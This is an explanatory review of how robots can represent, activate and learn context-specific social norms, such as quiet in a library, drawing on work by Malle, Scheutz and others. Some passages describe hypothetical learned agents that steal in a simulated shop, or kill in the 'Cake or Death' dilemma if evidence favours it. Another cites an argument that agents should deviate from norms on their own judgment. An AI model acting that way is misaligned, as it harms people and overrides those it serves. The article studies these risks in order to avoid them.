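# Building robots that apply the right social norms in each context, and preventing the wrong norms from activating

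## Why a robot must select among its norms

Social norms are a community's shared rules about what its members should do, may do and must not do. People follow them in queues, at meals, in hospital wards and on the road, usually without thinking about it. Engineers who build robots for these places want them to follow the same rules, because a robot that ignores them is at least a nuisance and can do real harm. Most norms hold only in some situations, so a robot that stores many of them needs a way to pick out the few that apply in its current situation and ignore the rest.

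Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, illustrate this with a telephone that rings in a library. Its owner answers quickly, whispers "hold on", leaves the building and takes the call outside in a normal voice. At least three norms are at work:

- When someone calls you, answer the phone.
- In a library, do not talk on the phone.
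- In a library, you may whisper briefly.

If a robot obeyed all of these rules all the time, regardless of their conditions, then whenever a phone rang it would have to take the call under the first rule and stay silent under the second. This conflict would arise in the kitchen as well as in the reading room, and nothing in the list would resolve it. Restoring the conditions removes the conflict in the kitchen, where only the first rule applies, but not in the library, where the conditions of all three rules hold. There the phone's owner can use the permission to whisper, which is enough to count as answering, and then go outside, where the ban on talking no longer holds. Selecting norms by context therefore removes many contradictions, but not all of them.

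In DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), Reza Ghanadan, who managed a research programme on norms at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, said that people seem to hold an enormous number of norms, each highly specific to its context. A given situation activates only the relevant ones, and does so very fast, judging by how quickly people notice a violation. A machine that tested every rule before every movement would struggle to keep up. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, warn of a computational explosion if a robot compares each course of action it considers with its whole network of norms. As an invented example, a task of ten steps with five options at each step has almost ten million possible courses, and checking each of them against a thousand norms takes nearly ten billion comparisons. A good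 planner discards most of those courses early, but a shorter list of norms still reduces the number of comparisons.

### What counts as a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that each other follow it. Actions include omissions and mental acts as well as visible movements. A norm's prevalence is the share of people who follow it, and its deontic force is the strength of the demand, which ranges from suggesting or frowning upon an action to requiring or forbidding it. The definition doesn't mention punishment, so it includes norms that nobody has ever had to enforce.

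Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, typically expect a norm to require a majority who follow it and expect others to do so, though the threshold may vary with the type of norm and the community. They also allow for an illusory norm, which an agent holds because it believes others follow and expect it, when they do neither. A designer who guesses at the rules of a library could easily give a robot such norms, and the robot would then behave consistently but wrongly.

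Malle and colleagues define an agent as complying with a norm only if it has the information that people follow and demand the behaviour, and acts as it does for that reason. A robot that is quiet in the library because its loudspeaker is weak conforms only by accident, and it would be just as quiet when someone needed a loud warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that a norm a person has adopted both guides that person's own behaviour and serves as a standard for judging behaviour. People who know a community's norms also find one another far more predictable, according to Robohub's *teaching robots to behave ethically*.

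The library scene includes all three main types of norm. "Answer the phone" is a prescription, "do not talk on the phone" is a prohibition, and "you may whisper" is a permission. Which of them apply depends on the context, meaning the combination of place, time, activity, roles and people present. A robot has to infer the context from cues, which are perceptible features that count as evidence for a context or a norm, such as rows of shelves, people reading in silence or a sign by the entrance. The norms that apply in one context make up its norm set. These sets seem to overlap very little, at least for prescriptions. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to one scene.

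Norms are easy to confuse with preferences, and a robot builder has reason to keep them apart. Malle and colleagues give the example of adding milk to coffee, which is a widespread preference because many people do it but nobody insists that others do the same. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Most customers in a café do both, so a robot that inferred norms only from how often it observed a behaviour might correct customers who take their coffee black.

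Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity apply to many more actions and contexts than any norm does, which makes them poor instructions. "Respect other people" is sound advice in both a library and a football stadium, but the robot still needs to find out where to keep its voice down.

### Where norms enter a robot's software

A cognitive architecture is the framework of an intelligent machine's software. It consists of the components for perceiving, remembering, planning, moving and speaking, and the ways they exchange information. The framework stays the same from job to job, though its contents can change. One example is DIARC, a robot architecture used at Tufts University, which has components for vision, navigation, action planning and language.

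Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* that people use norms in perception, reasoning, action and communication, and that robots will have to do the same in human-robot interaction (HRI). In their example, someone asks a kitchen robot for a tool to cut a tomato. The robot's language component turns the request into a goal, and a goal manager breaks the goal into three steps: find the object, pick it up and bring it. The robot searches the scene for something with a sharp edge and chooses a knife. When picking it up, the robot should follow the social rule of grasping a knife by the blade so that the handle points towards the receiver, unless the blade is dirty or in use. In the example the blade is dirty, so the robot takes the handle.

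The robot now has to approach a person while holding a knife. Before each action, it compares the scene it is about to create with scenes in its memory. The closest match is an attack from behind with a baseball bat, with a similarity score of 0.4465. A surprise bouquet of flowers scores 0.4285, and someone calling out a warning while carrying a hot saucepan past other people scores 0.2910. Because the closest match is a moral violation, the robot changes its plan to alert the person before moving. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot can go ahead.

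The bouquet scene came very close to ranking first. The check looks only at the closest scene, so the robot's behavior here depends entirely on which memory ranks first. If it had been the bouquet, the robot would have walked up unannounced with a knife. Sarathy and colleagues present the case as a proof of concept, not a trial with people, and they note that the scores do not lie on any particular scale.

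The difference between the types of norm matters most in planning. In the scheme that Malle and colleagues propose, prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals that the robot already has, and prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when doing so would involve something forbidden. To limit checking, they suggest that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions of its present context, which are few, and safe to pursue if the right ones are active. The robot would ask a person before pursuing a goal outside that set. Ribino and Lodato, at the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, have their robots apply norms after making a plan, adding actions that the norms call for and deleting undesirable ones.

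Robots also need norms for speech. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz count a moral vocabulary among the basic elements of moral competence, because an agent without one cannot communicate about norms. For example, a robot that breaks off a conversation and leaves the room should be able to explain why.

More recent designs combine several of these functions. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control architecture for robots that recognise social norms, act on them and learn them over time while interacting with people. The architecture uses a standard model of how an agent forms intentions from its beliefs and desires, together with large language models and fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree.

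### Spreading activation

All of this requires the robot to use what it perceives to identify the relevant norms. One possible method comes from the psychology of memory.

Theories of semantic memory (the store of general knowledge about words and things) often treat it as a network in which links join related concepts. When a person reads or hears a word, its concept becomes active, and some of that activation passes along the links to neighbouring concepts, which then come to mind more easily. This is the usual explanation of why people recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". Ross Quillian built spreading activation into a model of memory in 1967, and Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus extended the model in 1975.

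*Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) examines what determines whether an item comes to mind. People memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park" and then judged, as fast as they could, whether a sentence was one they had studied. On Anderson's account, activation spreads from all the concepts in the sentence at once, and the person recognises the fact when the streams meet and their combined level reaches a threshold. Each concept has a limited amount of activation to pass on, so the more facts people had learned about lawyers, the more paths had to share it and the longer they took to judge a sentence about a lawyer.

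The same process can select norms if they take the place of facts. For example, a robot might detect shelves, silence and a ringing phone. Each cue passes activation to the norms linked to it, and a norm that receives enough activation to reach its threshold can influence what the robot does next. Designers don't have to write a separate rule for every combination of cues, and unrelated norms stay out of the calculation. However, it is an assumption that the process works for norms as it does for facts. Anderson's experiments tested memory for sentences, and a person recalling the wrong sentence does less damage than a robot following the wrong norm.

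### The proposal of 2015 and two ways to fail

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) first presented their proposal at a conference on robot ethics, and it appeared as a chapter under the same title in 2017. They argue that robots need a norm capacity to be collaborators and social partners, meaning the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply social and moral norms. In their account of the human capacity, people learn norms flexibly, even though norms share a general logical format, and store them in a structured way. Context activates these norms, and people keep updating them. The proposal leaves open how activation works and explores two possible models. According to a later account, either the robot first identifies its context, or single features of the scene activate norms directly.

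The engineering lagged behind this theory. In May 2017 DARPA, which helped fund the work, reported that Malle's team had produced a model of human norms that programmers can code into machines, along with an algorithm for learning norms from human data. But in the same announcement, Ghanadan said that researchers did not yet know how to build meaningful norm processing into effective architectures. Robots also have to learn norms, because designers cannot specify them all beforehand. The abstract of *Learning How to Behave*, a review of moral competence in social robots, calls it impossible to program the vast network of human norms in advance.

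A robot that selects norms by activation can fail in two ways. In false activation, a norm becomes active in a context where it does not apply, as when the robot detects a wall of books in a family's living room and starts to whisper. The robot can also miss a norm, which then stays inactive in a context where it applies. For example, Olson (2025), in a thesis on teaching norms to artificial agents, writes that Google's voice assistant does not yet know not to tell him the weather while he is asleep.

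Human memory is prone to something like false activation. Anderson reports an experiment in which people learned that a doctor touched a debutante and that the doctor amused a lawyer. They then had to say whether "touched" and "lawyer" came from the same sentence. They were much slower, and wrong more often, than when the sentences did not share a doctor. Anderson attributes this to the shared doctor, which links words from different sentences. Norms may have the same problem, since Ghanadan describes them as activated in bundles, linked by the contexts in which they apply.

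A designer must trade missed norms against false activations. A lower threshold lets a norm activate on less evidence, so the robot misses fewer norms but activates more false ones. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. The right setting also depends on how much harm an error would do, which differs by type of norm. A falsely active prescription gives the robot an unwanted goal, a false prohibition stops it in the middle of something useful, and a false permission confirms a goal it should have dropped. Missing a prohibition will often be worse than any of these, because the plan may contain nothing else to stop the robot.

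## Choosing how the machine represents a norm

A robot has to store a norm before it can activate it, and the storage format limits what the robot can do with the norm. For example, "Be quiet in the library" contains an action, a place and a demand that some people make of others. Proposed formats differ in how many of these parts they record and how they connect them.

### The conditional rule

The simplest format is an if-then rule. Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as one or more context conditions, followed by an arrow and an action or state. A deontic operator in front of the action marks it as obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permissible (P). The library norm then reads:

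in(library, X) ⟹ O state(X, quiet)

In words, if an agent X is in the library, X must be quiet. A designer can add conditions, such as "the reading room is open", and the rule applies when all the conditions are true.

Malle and colleagues doubt that human norms come with a long list of conditions like this. They find it more plausible that people combine the features they notice into an estimate of how likely it is that they are in a given context. The features can then differ a little from one visit to the next, so people can still recognize a library when a pillar hides its front desk.

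The arrow raises a different problem. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" usually means material implication, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. In every other case it counts as true. Suppose that a robot reads its rules this way while it is in the kitchen:

1. The robot is not in the library.
2. Therefore, either the robot is not in the library or the robot must shout. (An "either/or" statement is true if one of its halves is true.)
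3. Therefore, if the robot is in the library, it must shout. (In this logic, "either not P or Q" means the same as "if P then Q".)

Every step is valid, and the same steps would prove any other duty in the library, including the opposite one. The robot won't start shouting, because the first line stops being true once it enters the library. But it would give useless answers if someone in the kitchen asked how to behave in the library, or if it had to plan an errand there. A program can avoid the problem by treating the arrow as an instruction to add a duty when the conditions match, and by never deriving new rules from old ones, but then it can't reason about its rules.

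Material implication also handles exceptions badly. If everyone in the library must be quiet, it follows that everyone in a burning library must be quiet. A designer who adds a rule to shout a warning during a fire gives the robot two duties it can't both fulfil.

### Relating the action to its context

Malle and colleagues mention that material implication has unattractive properties for reasoning about obligations, and they suggest a format without the arrow. In D(A, C), the deontic operator D expresses the relation between an action A and a context C. The library norm becomes O(quiet, library). Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle use almost the same format in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, but they attach the context to the operator as a subscript.

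The kitchen derivation fails here, because the robot's location doesn't affect whether this relation holds between shouting and libraries. The fire no longer causes a contradiction either, because O(quiet, library) doesn't entail O(quiet, burning library). The designer can therefore add the duty to shout as a separate norm.

However, with the arrow, the duty followed whenever its condition became true. O(quiet, library) is a fact about libraries that is true wherever the robot is, so the designer has to add a mechanism that brings the norm into force when the robot enters the library. The robot also needs a default assumption that the norm still holds in a library on a rainy Tuesday, since this no longer follows automatically.

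### Force, prevalence and community

Neither format records how strong a norm is, so it can't distinguish a library that asks for quiet from one that ejects people for whispering. Malle and colleagues record strength by letting the operator take a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. Doubling a value on the first scale and subtracting 1 converts it to the second, so 0.9 becomes 0.8. The second scale is easier to read because the sign gives the type of norm and the distance from 0 gives its strength.

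The values have some basis in how people talk. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to rank the terms for demands by strength. A robot could use this vocabulary to estimate force from what people tell it. But the ranking doesn't show how much stronger "required" is than "suggested", so any arithmetic on the values is a modelling choice. Malle and colleagues use force to set the priority of the goals that prescriptions create, and robots can also use it to settle conflicts between norms.

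The middle of the scale has too many meanings. It represents both an explicit permission, such as "you may whisper", and an action that nobody has an opinion about. If the robot averages people's views, the middle can also represent a sharp disagreement. For example, when half of a library's visitors insist on greeting the librarian aloud and the other half insist on silence, the average is 0, which makes greeting optional, although none of the visitors thinks it is.

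*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024), a formal theory of how to learn norms from what people say, uses three mutually exclusive statuses (obligatory, impermissible and optional) instead of a single scale. It represents weaker claims as sets of these statuses. In the paper's example, a visitor to a remote island hears from several people that nobody has to wear shoes in public, but doesn't know whether shoes are optional or forbidden. The visitor can record the set {optional, impermissible} and narrow it later, whereas on a single scale the visitor would have to choose a point between the two.

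The fullest format is the tuple, a fixed list of entries. Malle, Rosen and colleagues define a norm by its community, context, action, deontic operator with a force, and prevalence. With invented numbers for the last two entries, the library norm might look like this:

⟨visitors to the town library; library; being quiet; prescription with force 0.8; prevalence 0.9⟩

If the robot moves to a university library where students work in groups, a designer can add a second tuple with the same context and action but a different community, force and prevalence. The earlier formats would need to treat the two libraries as different contexts.

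Force and prevalence are separate entries because neither determines the other. Malle and colleagues note that people sometimes keep demanding a behaviour as norms change, even though fewer and fewer of them practise it. Nearly everyone may also follow a weak norm if doing so benefits them. Malle and colleagues also describe a proposal that merges the two entries by treating prevalence as the uncertainty around the estimated force. This saves an entry, but it makes a rule that few people follow look like a rule the robot knows little about. A rule that few people follow calls for a decision about whether to follow the minority, while a rule the robot knows little about calls for more observation.

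### Reading the uncertainty intervals

A robot can be unsure whether a norm exists. Sarathy and colleagues represent this uncertainty with Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The robot has one unit of belief and can assign some of it to "the norm holds" and some to "the norm does not hold", and leave the rest uncommitted.

The result is an interval [α, β]. Its lower end α, called belief, is the share committed to the norm. Its upper end β, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share committed against the norm. The width β − α is therefore the uncommitted share, and the centre shows whether the evidence favours the norm or counts against it.

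A single probability can't distinguish evenly split evidence from no evidence. A robot that has watched a thousand library visitors, half of whom followed a supposed norm, might give the norm a probability of 0.5, and so might a robot that has never seen a library. Dempster-Shafer theory uses an interval instead, which is close to [0.5, 0.5] for the first robot and [0, 1] for the second.

Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the format with five library norms and intervals of their own choosing. The shares and centres in the table follow from the intervals:

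| Norm in the library | Interval | Committed for | Committed against | Uncommitted | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Reading is permissible | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.875 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

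The first three norms have high centres and narrow intervals, so the robot is confident that they hold. The fourth has a low centre, so the robot is fairly confident that nobody has to talk.

The fourth and fifth intervals are both 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues call the fourth tight and the fifth wider. The robot has the same amount of evidence in both cases. All the evidence about a duty to talk points one way, while the evidence about a ban on talking is divided. It may be divided because the context is too coarse. Sarathy and colleagues mention a learner who hears a group talk at the checkout counter and concludes that talking is permitted in the library. A robot that treated the counter and the reading room as separate contexts might find a clear rule for each.

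The list may also be inconsistent. If being quiet rules out talking, any evidence for a duty to be quiet is also evidence for a ban on talking, so belief in the ban should be at least 0.9, but the table gives 0.3. The two entries are consistent only if a person can talk and still count as quiet, for example by speaking softly. The format stores an interval for each norm and doesn't check the norms against one another. Sarathy and colleagues group norms with the same context and operator into a "norm frame", which lets a learner connect the ban on yelling with the ban on talking, but the duty to be quiet belongs to a different frame.

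These intervals measure how sure the robot is that a norm holds, not the norm's deontic force. A robot can be quite sure of a weak norm, such as pushing in your chair, or unsure of a strong one, such as a ban on photographing rare books. Malle, Rosen and colleagues instead allow intervals around the force and the prevalence, to show how precisely the robot has estimated each number.

*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* gives a philosophical reason for preferring this theory to ordinary probability. A robot can't observe people's beliefs as it can observe dice rolls, so it has no sound way to assign prior probabilities to their normative beliefs. But it can estimate how likely a speaker is to be honest in a given situation. If the robot thinks that an islander who whispers "you don't have to wear shoes" is honest with probability 0.8, it commits 0.8 to {optional, impermissible} and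 leaves 0.2 uncommitted. It would give less weight to a barista who orders a customer to put on shoes just after his boss has scolded him.

### Whether a weighted link is a norm

A robot that selects norms by spreading activation also stores weights on the links between cues and norms. Suppose a robot's only information about libraries is a link from "bookshelves" to "speak softly" with a weight of 0.7. When it detects shelves, it lowers its voice. It behaves well, but it isn't obvious that it has a norm.

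According to Malle and colleagues, to represent a norm or comply with one, an agent must know that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other. The link's weight gives the agent neither piece of knowledge. It might come from counting how often people near bookshelves speak softly, which would at best reflect whether people follow the instruction. A link from "rain" to "carry an umbrella" could have the same weight, although carrying one is only a preference.

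If the librarian announces that nobody minds talking on the second floor any more, a robot that stores the norm as a tuple can lower the norm's force for that floor. A robot with only a link can lower the link's weight, but it will then also speak more loudly near every other bookshelf.

People can also follow a norm without thinking about what their community expects. Malle and colleagues cite studies in which litter on the floor activated the norm against littering and the sight of a library activated the norm of being quiet. The participants probably did not stop to review their community's expectations each time. They can still meet the condition, because it concerns what an agent knows, and an agent can know something without thinking of it at that moment. Most library visitors who lower their voices automatically could say afterwards that others expect it of them, which a robot with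 only the bare link could not do.

The designer can solve this by making the link point to a full record of the norm. The weight then represents only how strongly bookshelves indicate that the norm is relevant, and the record stores the norm's force and prevalence. This satisfies the condition if "knowing" means storing these two facts and using them to decide what to do. A philosopher might also require understanding what it means to demand something, but a robot with the record can at least answer questions about the norm and update the record when people's expectations change.

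Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, question whether the norm has to be entirely inside the robot. They draw on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, in which a person's thinking can include external things such as a notebook, and treat norms as systems that external cues help to support. On this view, a sign by the entrance or a reader's frown could supply part of the norm. The bare link would still not be enough, because the robot would need to recognise the frown as a demand. Arnold and Scheutz keep explicit guidance and want to spread it across the joint activity of people and machines.

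### Explicit norms and learned rewards

Some researchers prefer not to store norms as separate records. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that measures success. The result is a policy, which specifies an action for each state of the world. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent first infers the reward from the behaviour of others. With either method, a robot might learn to be quiet in the library without storing a record of that norm.

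In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) argue that systems of explicit rules can't reason about anything their designers left out, actively learn new ethical rules, or act sensibly while unsure which rule is right. They propose instead that the robot treat the correct ethical reward function as a hidden fact about the world. The robot looks for evidence about this function and chooses actions by their expected reward, including the value of what it would learn from them.

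One of their test cases is a deliberately silly dilemma called Cake or Death. Baking cakes earns a reward of 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and everything else earns 0. A robot that considers both equally likely and has to act at once expects 0.5 from baking and 1.5 from killing, so it kills. If it can first find out which is right without losing any reward, it expects 2, so it finds out before it acts. A fixed rule can't give a robot this motive to ask. But the robot's behavior also depends heavily on the evidence, since it will kill if it learns that killing is right.

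Olson makes a related complaint about systems that learn ethics purely from what people believe. Such systems produce ethical outputs only if they are lucky with their inputs, and he wants them to have moral guard rails. His point also applies to explicit norms, because the tuple could easily represent a cruel practice that a community follows and demands.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue for explicit norms, mainly for the sake of accountability. If someone asks a robot in a queue what it is doing, it may need to explain how it learned to queue, that it wants a ticket, or how queues work. The paper argues that a robot that has only inferred preferences from behaviour has no rules or reasons to consult for such answers, and none that people can inspect and change when it makes a mistake. Observed behaviour can also mislead, because actions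 that look like different policies may follow the same norm. For example, one person may help someone in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding their hand.

A simulated shop illustrates the danger of learning from bad examples. An agent with $50 can buy a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to it, or steal the trinket and risk a penalty of 100. Buying earns about 30. Stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that probability is below roughly 30%. An agent that inferred its reward from watching shoppers steal would learn to steal. A robot that learned explicit norms from thieves would have the same problem, but people could find the bad norm and delete it.

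A further argument concerns norms that depend on the past. A visitor standing at the library exit with a book may leave if she has come from the checkout desk, but must go back if she has come straight from the shelves. If the robot's description of the state includes only the location and the book, these two cases are identical, and a policy that picks one action per state will get one of them wrong. Arnold and colleagues show this with a three-state example in which the correct action in one state alternates, so any fixed choice breaks the norms half the time. They concede that adding the right piece of history to the state, such as "has checked out", would fix the problem. But something other than inverse reinforcement learning would have to work out which piece of history matters. The robot that Abel and colleagues propose uses its past observations to estimate the current state, but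 its reward still depends only on the state and the action.

Explicit norms also help a robot refuse an order and explain why. Abel and colleagues describe a system by Briggs and Scheutz that checks each instruction against conditions, including whether the robot knows how to do the task and whether doing it would violate a normative principle. If a visitor tells such a robot to call out a name across the reading room, it can refuse and state the norm. Scheutz and Little add, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, that purely learned policies can represent a choice of action but not a conflict between norms. However, if a learned policy controls the robot and the list of norms is used only to answer questions, the robot may cite a norm that didn't influence what it did.

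The strongest objection to explicit norms is that someone has to write them all in advance. Arnold and colleagues reply that a robot can learn explicit norms by translating spoken instructions into logic or by inferring logical rules from examples of behaviour, though they admit the second method remains difficult. Abel and colleagues criticise an earlier neural network for making its ethical rules opaque, so both sides want a system that can learn and explain itself.

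Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a reinforcement learner maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy a set of explicit norms. In a small grid world, for example, they forbid one of two goals, and the agent learns to go to the other even though the forbidden one is easier to reach. They write more complex norms as "always: if C, then duty", and call C the activating condition. The "always" blocks the kitchen derivation because the rule has to hold at every moment, including any that the robot spends in the library, but it does not solve the problem of the burning library.

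Scheutz and Little tested a later hybrid in a simulated supermarket. Their agent watches others perform a task. In each state, it treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one they take, permissible if it is one of several they take, and forbidden if they never take it. After 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets, the agent had found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 locations where it had a decision to make. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. Early in training on the full shopping task, the ordinary learner sometimes violated norms more than 50 times in one attempt.

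The speed is impressive, but few of these "obligations" are norms as Malle and colleagues define them. Shoppers don't demand, for example, that others step north at a particular floor tile. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the agent classifies as obligatory may simply be the best one. A deontic operator makes such a rule explicit, but the rule may still describe only a habit. The method also assumes that every action succeeds, so if someone bumped the agent into an unfamiliar spot, it would classify its own location as forbidden. The general rules that their second algorithm extracts by comparing demonstrations are more promising, because they include requirements that people do place on each other, such as paying at some point during the shopping trip.

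### The spirit of a norm

A robot can act badly even with a correct norm if it follows the wording too closely. A library robot that must be quiet might flash a bright light to get a visitor's attention, which makes no sound but disturbs the readers. It might also whisper to a visitor who is hard of hearing, then repeat the whisper five times.

Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that both logic-based and data-based approaches to machine ethics have neglected the spirit of a norm, which a rigid interpretation often misses. They consider data-driven techniques such as reinforcement learning inadequate for capturing it when robots and people interact in real time, and they call for combining common-sense inference with learning from data.

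None of the formats above has an entry for a norm's purpose. A designer could add one, such as "so that others can concentrate", and the robot could use it to reject the flashing light. But the robot would have to work out what disturbs concentration, using knowledge that the norm doesn't contain.

A purpose would also give the robot grounds for breaking the norm. Singh and Singh (2023) argue in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* that responsible agents must respect the norms that apply but deviate from them when blind compliance may lead to worse outcomes. A robot that can deviate from norms can also misjudge when to do so. Explicit norms make such mistakes easier to discuss, since the robot can at least report which norm it set aside and why.

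### What each format lets activation do

The choice of format determines what an activation mechanism has to work with:

| Format | The library norm | What activation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | in(library, X) ⟹ O state(X, quiet) | Use the conditions as cues, and test them again before the robot acts |
| Action–context relation | O(quiet, library) | Activate the context first, then the norms attached to it |
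| Tuple | Community, context, action, force, prevalence | Search only one community's norms, and pass force on to the planner |
| Norm with an interval | Obligation to be quiet, [0.9, 1] | Treat doubtful norms differently from well-supported ones |
| Bare weighted link | "Bookshelves" to "speak softly", 0.7 | Respond to partial evidence, with no record to check the result against |
| Learned reward or policy | No separate entry | Nothing, because there is no stored norm to activate |

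A designer can combine several of these representations, for instance by having weighted links lead to tuples that also list their conditions. Multiplying a norm's activation by its force would make important norms activate more easily, but it would also cause false activations. Suppose that a robot in a hospital café sees a surgeon, which is weak evidence (0.3) for the norm of scrubbing before surgery, and a tray rack, which is strong evidence (0.8) for the norm of returning trays. If the norms' forces are 1 and 0.3, the products are 0.3 and 0.24, and the surgical norm ranks above the tray norm in the café. It is safer to let the evidence determine activation and to use force afterwards.

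Intervals can help when some errors are worse than others. A designer most concerned about missed prohibitions could have the robot obey a prohibition if its plausibility is above 0.5, but adopt a prescription only if its belief is above 0.5. With the library intervals, the robot would be quiet, because belief in that duty is 0.9, and would refrain from talking, because the ban has a plausibility of 0.6. A robot that used only the centre of the ban's interval, 0.45, would ignore the ban.

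## Collecting the norms of each context

After choosing a format for the norms, a designer has to collect them. For a hospital robot, this means finding out what people may, must and must not do in a patient's room, in the corridor and in the nurses' break room. In their 2020 general methodology, Malle and colleagues call the first such collection a starting norm base. To build it, the designer decides which community the robot will join and what role it will have there, then asks members of that community about the norms in each context where the robot will work.

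The norm base can be pictured as a cube, with contexts along one side, the robot's possible actions along another, and deontic operators with their force along the third. Each filled cell is a norm, and the slice for one context is that context's norm set. Most of the cube stays empty. A robot with 12 contexts and 200 actions, for example, has 2,400 pairs of context and action, but people might name only ten norms for each operator in a context. The robot treats an action without a norm as irrelevant to that context, so it can't tell whether people have no norm about the action or were never asked about it.

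### Asking people to name norms

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) tried two ways of asking people about norms. In the generation task, people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and typed the norms that came to mind. The analysis covered 119 people and eight scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Each person saw four scenes, for 60 seconds each, and answered the same question about all four: what they were supposed to do there, allowed to do, or not allowed to do. A sentence before each picture gave them a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. Two coders then merged answers with nearly the same meaning, such as "be quiet" and "be silent".

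People typed about six norms per scene, and the ones they agreed on most tended to come first. Agreement was modest. On average, 37% of participants named any given prescription among a scene's top ten, and 27% named any given prohibition. Of the top-ten prescriptions, 87.5% appeared in only one scene's list, but only 48.8% of the prohibitions did. (The figure of 95% for prescriptions, mentioned earlier, counts only the top seven in each scene.)

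Malle and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because prescriptions and prohibitions do different jobs. Prescriptions guide people as soon as they enter a scene, whereas a prohibition is useful only when someone considers the forbidden action. For example, some beaches need a rule against nudity because others allow it, but people don't think to list a ban on murder because no beach allows it.

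This is a problem for robot builders because a robot may consider actions that would never occur to a person. For example, a hospital robot with a low battery might plan to unplug a heart monitor and use the socket. The robot needs a rule against this, but hardly anyone would think to type one.

A larger follow-up with 120 people per norm type found the same differences, even when the question used "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". People might process "not allowed" more slowly because it contains a negation. Some participants instead said what came to mind when they saw each scene. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions matched any of the top ten associations. A designer therefore can't replace the survey with a database of word associations, even though one would be much easier to get.

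### Asking people to recognise norms

In the recognition task, the experimenters gave participants a scene, such as a library, and 14 actions. Participants judged the actions one at a time, answering yes or no to whether they were supposed to do each one there. Seven actions were local, meaning that people in the first experiment had often named them for that scene. The other seven were nonlocal, meaning that people had named them for other scenes. The analysis included 322 people.

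| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms named per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to local actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to nonlocal actions | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes" to a local action | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to say "yes" to a nonlocal action | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

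The generation task misses many norms that people recognize when asked directly. In the permission data that Sarathy and colleagues report, only 32% of people typed "using computers" for the library, but when the experimenters asked whether the seven local actions were permitted, people said yes 99% of the time.

Malle and colleagues use d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory, to measure how well people tell local from nonlocal norms. It corrects for a tendency to say yes, since a person who says yes to everything would accept every local norm without distinguishing it from nonlocal ones. It converts each acceptance rate to a z-score (the rate's position on a standard bell curve) and subtracts the nonlocal score from the local one. A d′ of 0 means that people accept both kinds equally often. The rates in the table give about 1.6 for prescriptions and 0.5 for prohibitions.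 The published averages across participants are 1.44 and 0.50.

Malle and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty telling which prohibitions belong to a scene. However, when they compute d′, they score every "yes" to a prohibition named for another scene as a mistake, and many of those answers may be right. A smoking ban named for the restaurant, for example, probably holds in the library too. A low d′ could simply mean that prohibitions apply more widely.

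The response times are better evidence. If a scene activates its norms in advance, people should accept local norms faster than nonlocal ones. They accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster, but local prohibitions more slowly. The slower responses to local prohibitions may be a fluke, since a replication with new scenes, still in progress at the time, found equally slow responses to local and nonlocal prohibitions. Contexts seem to activate prescriptions quickly but prohibitions poorly, which is a reason for a robot to look up prohibitions when it considers an action.

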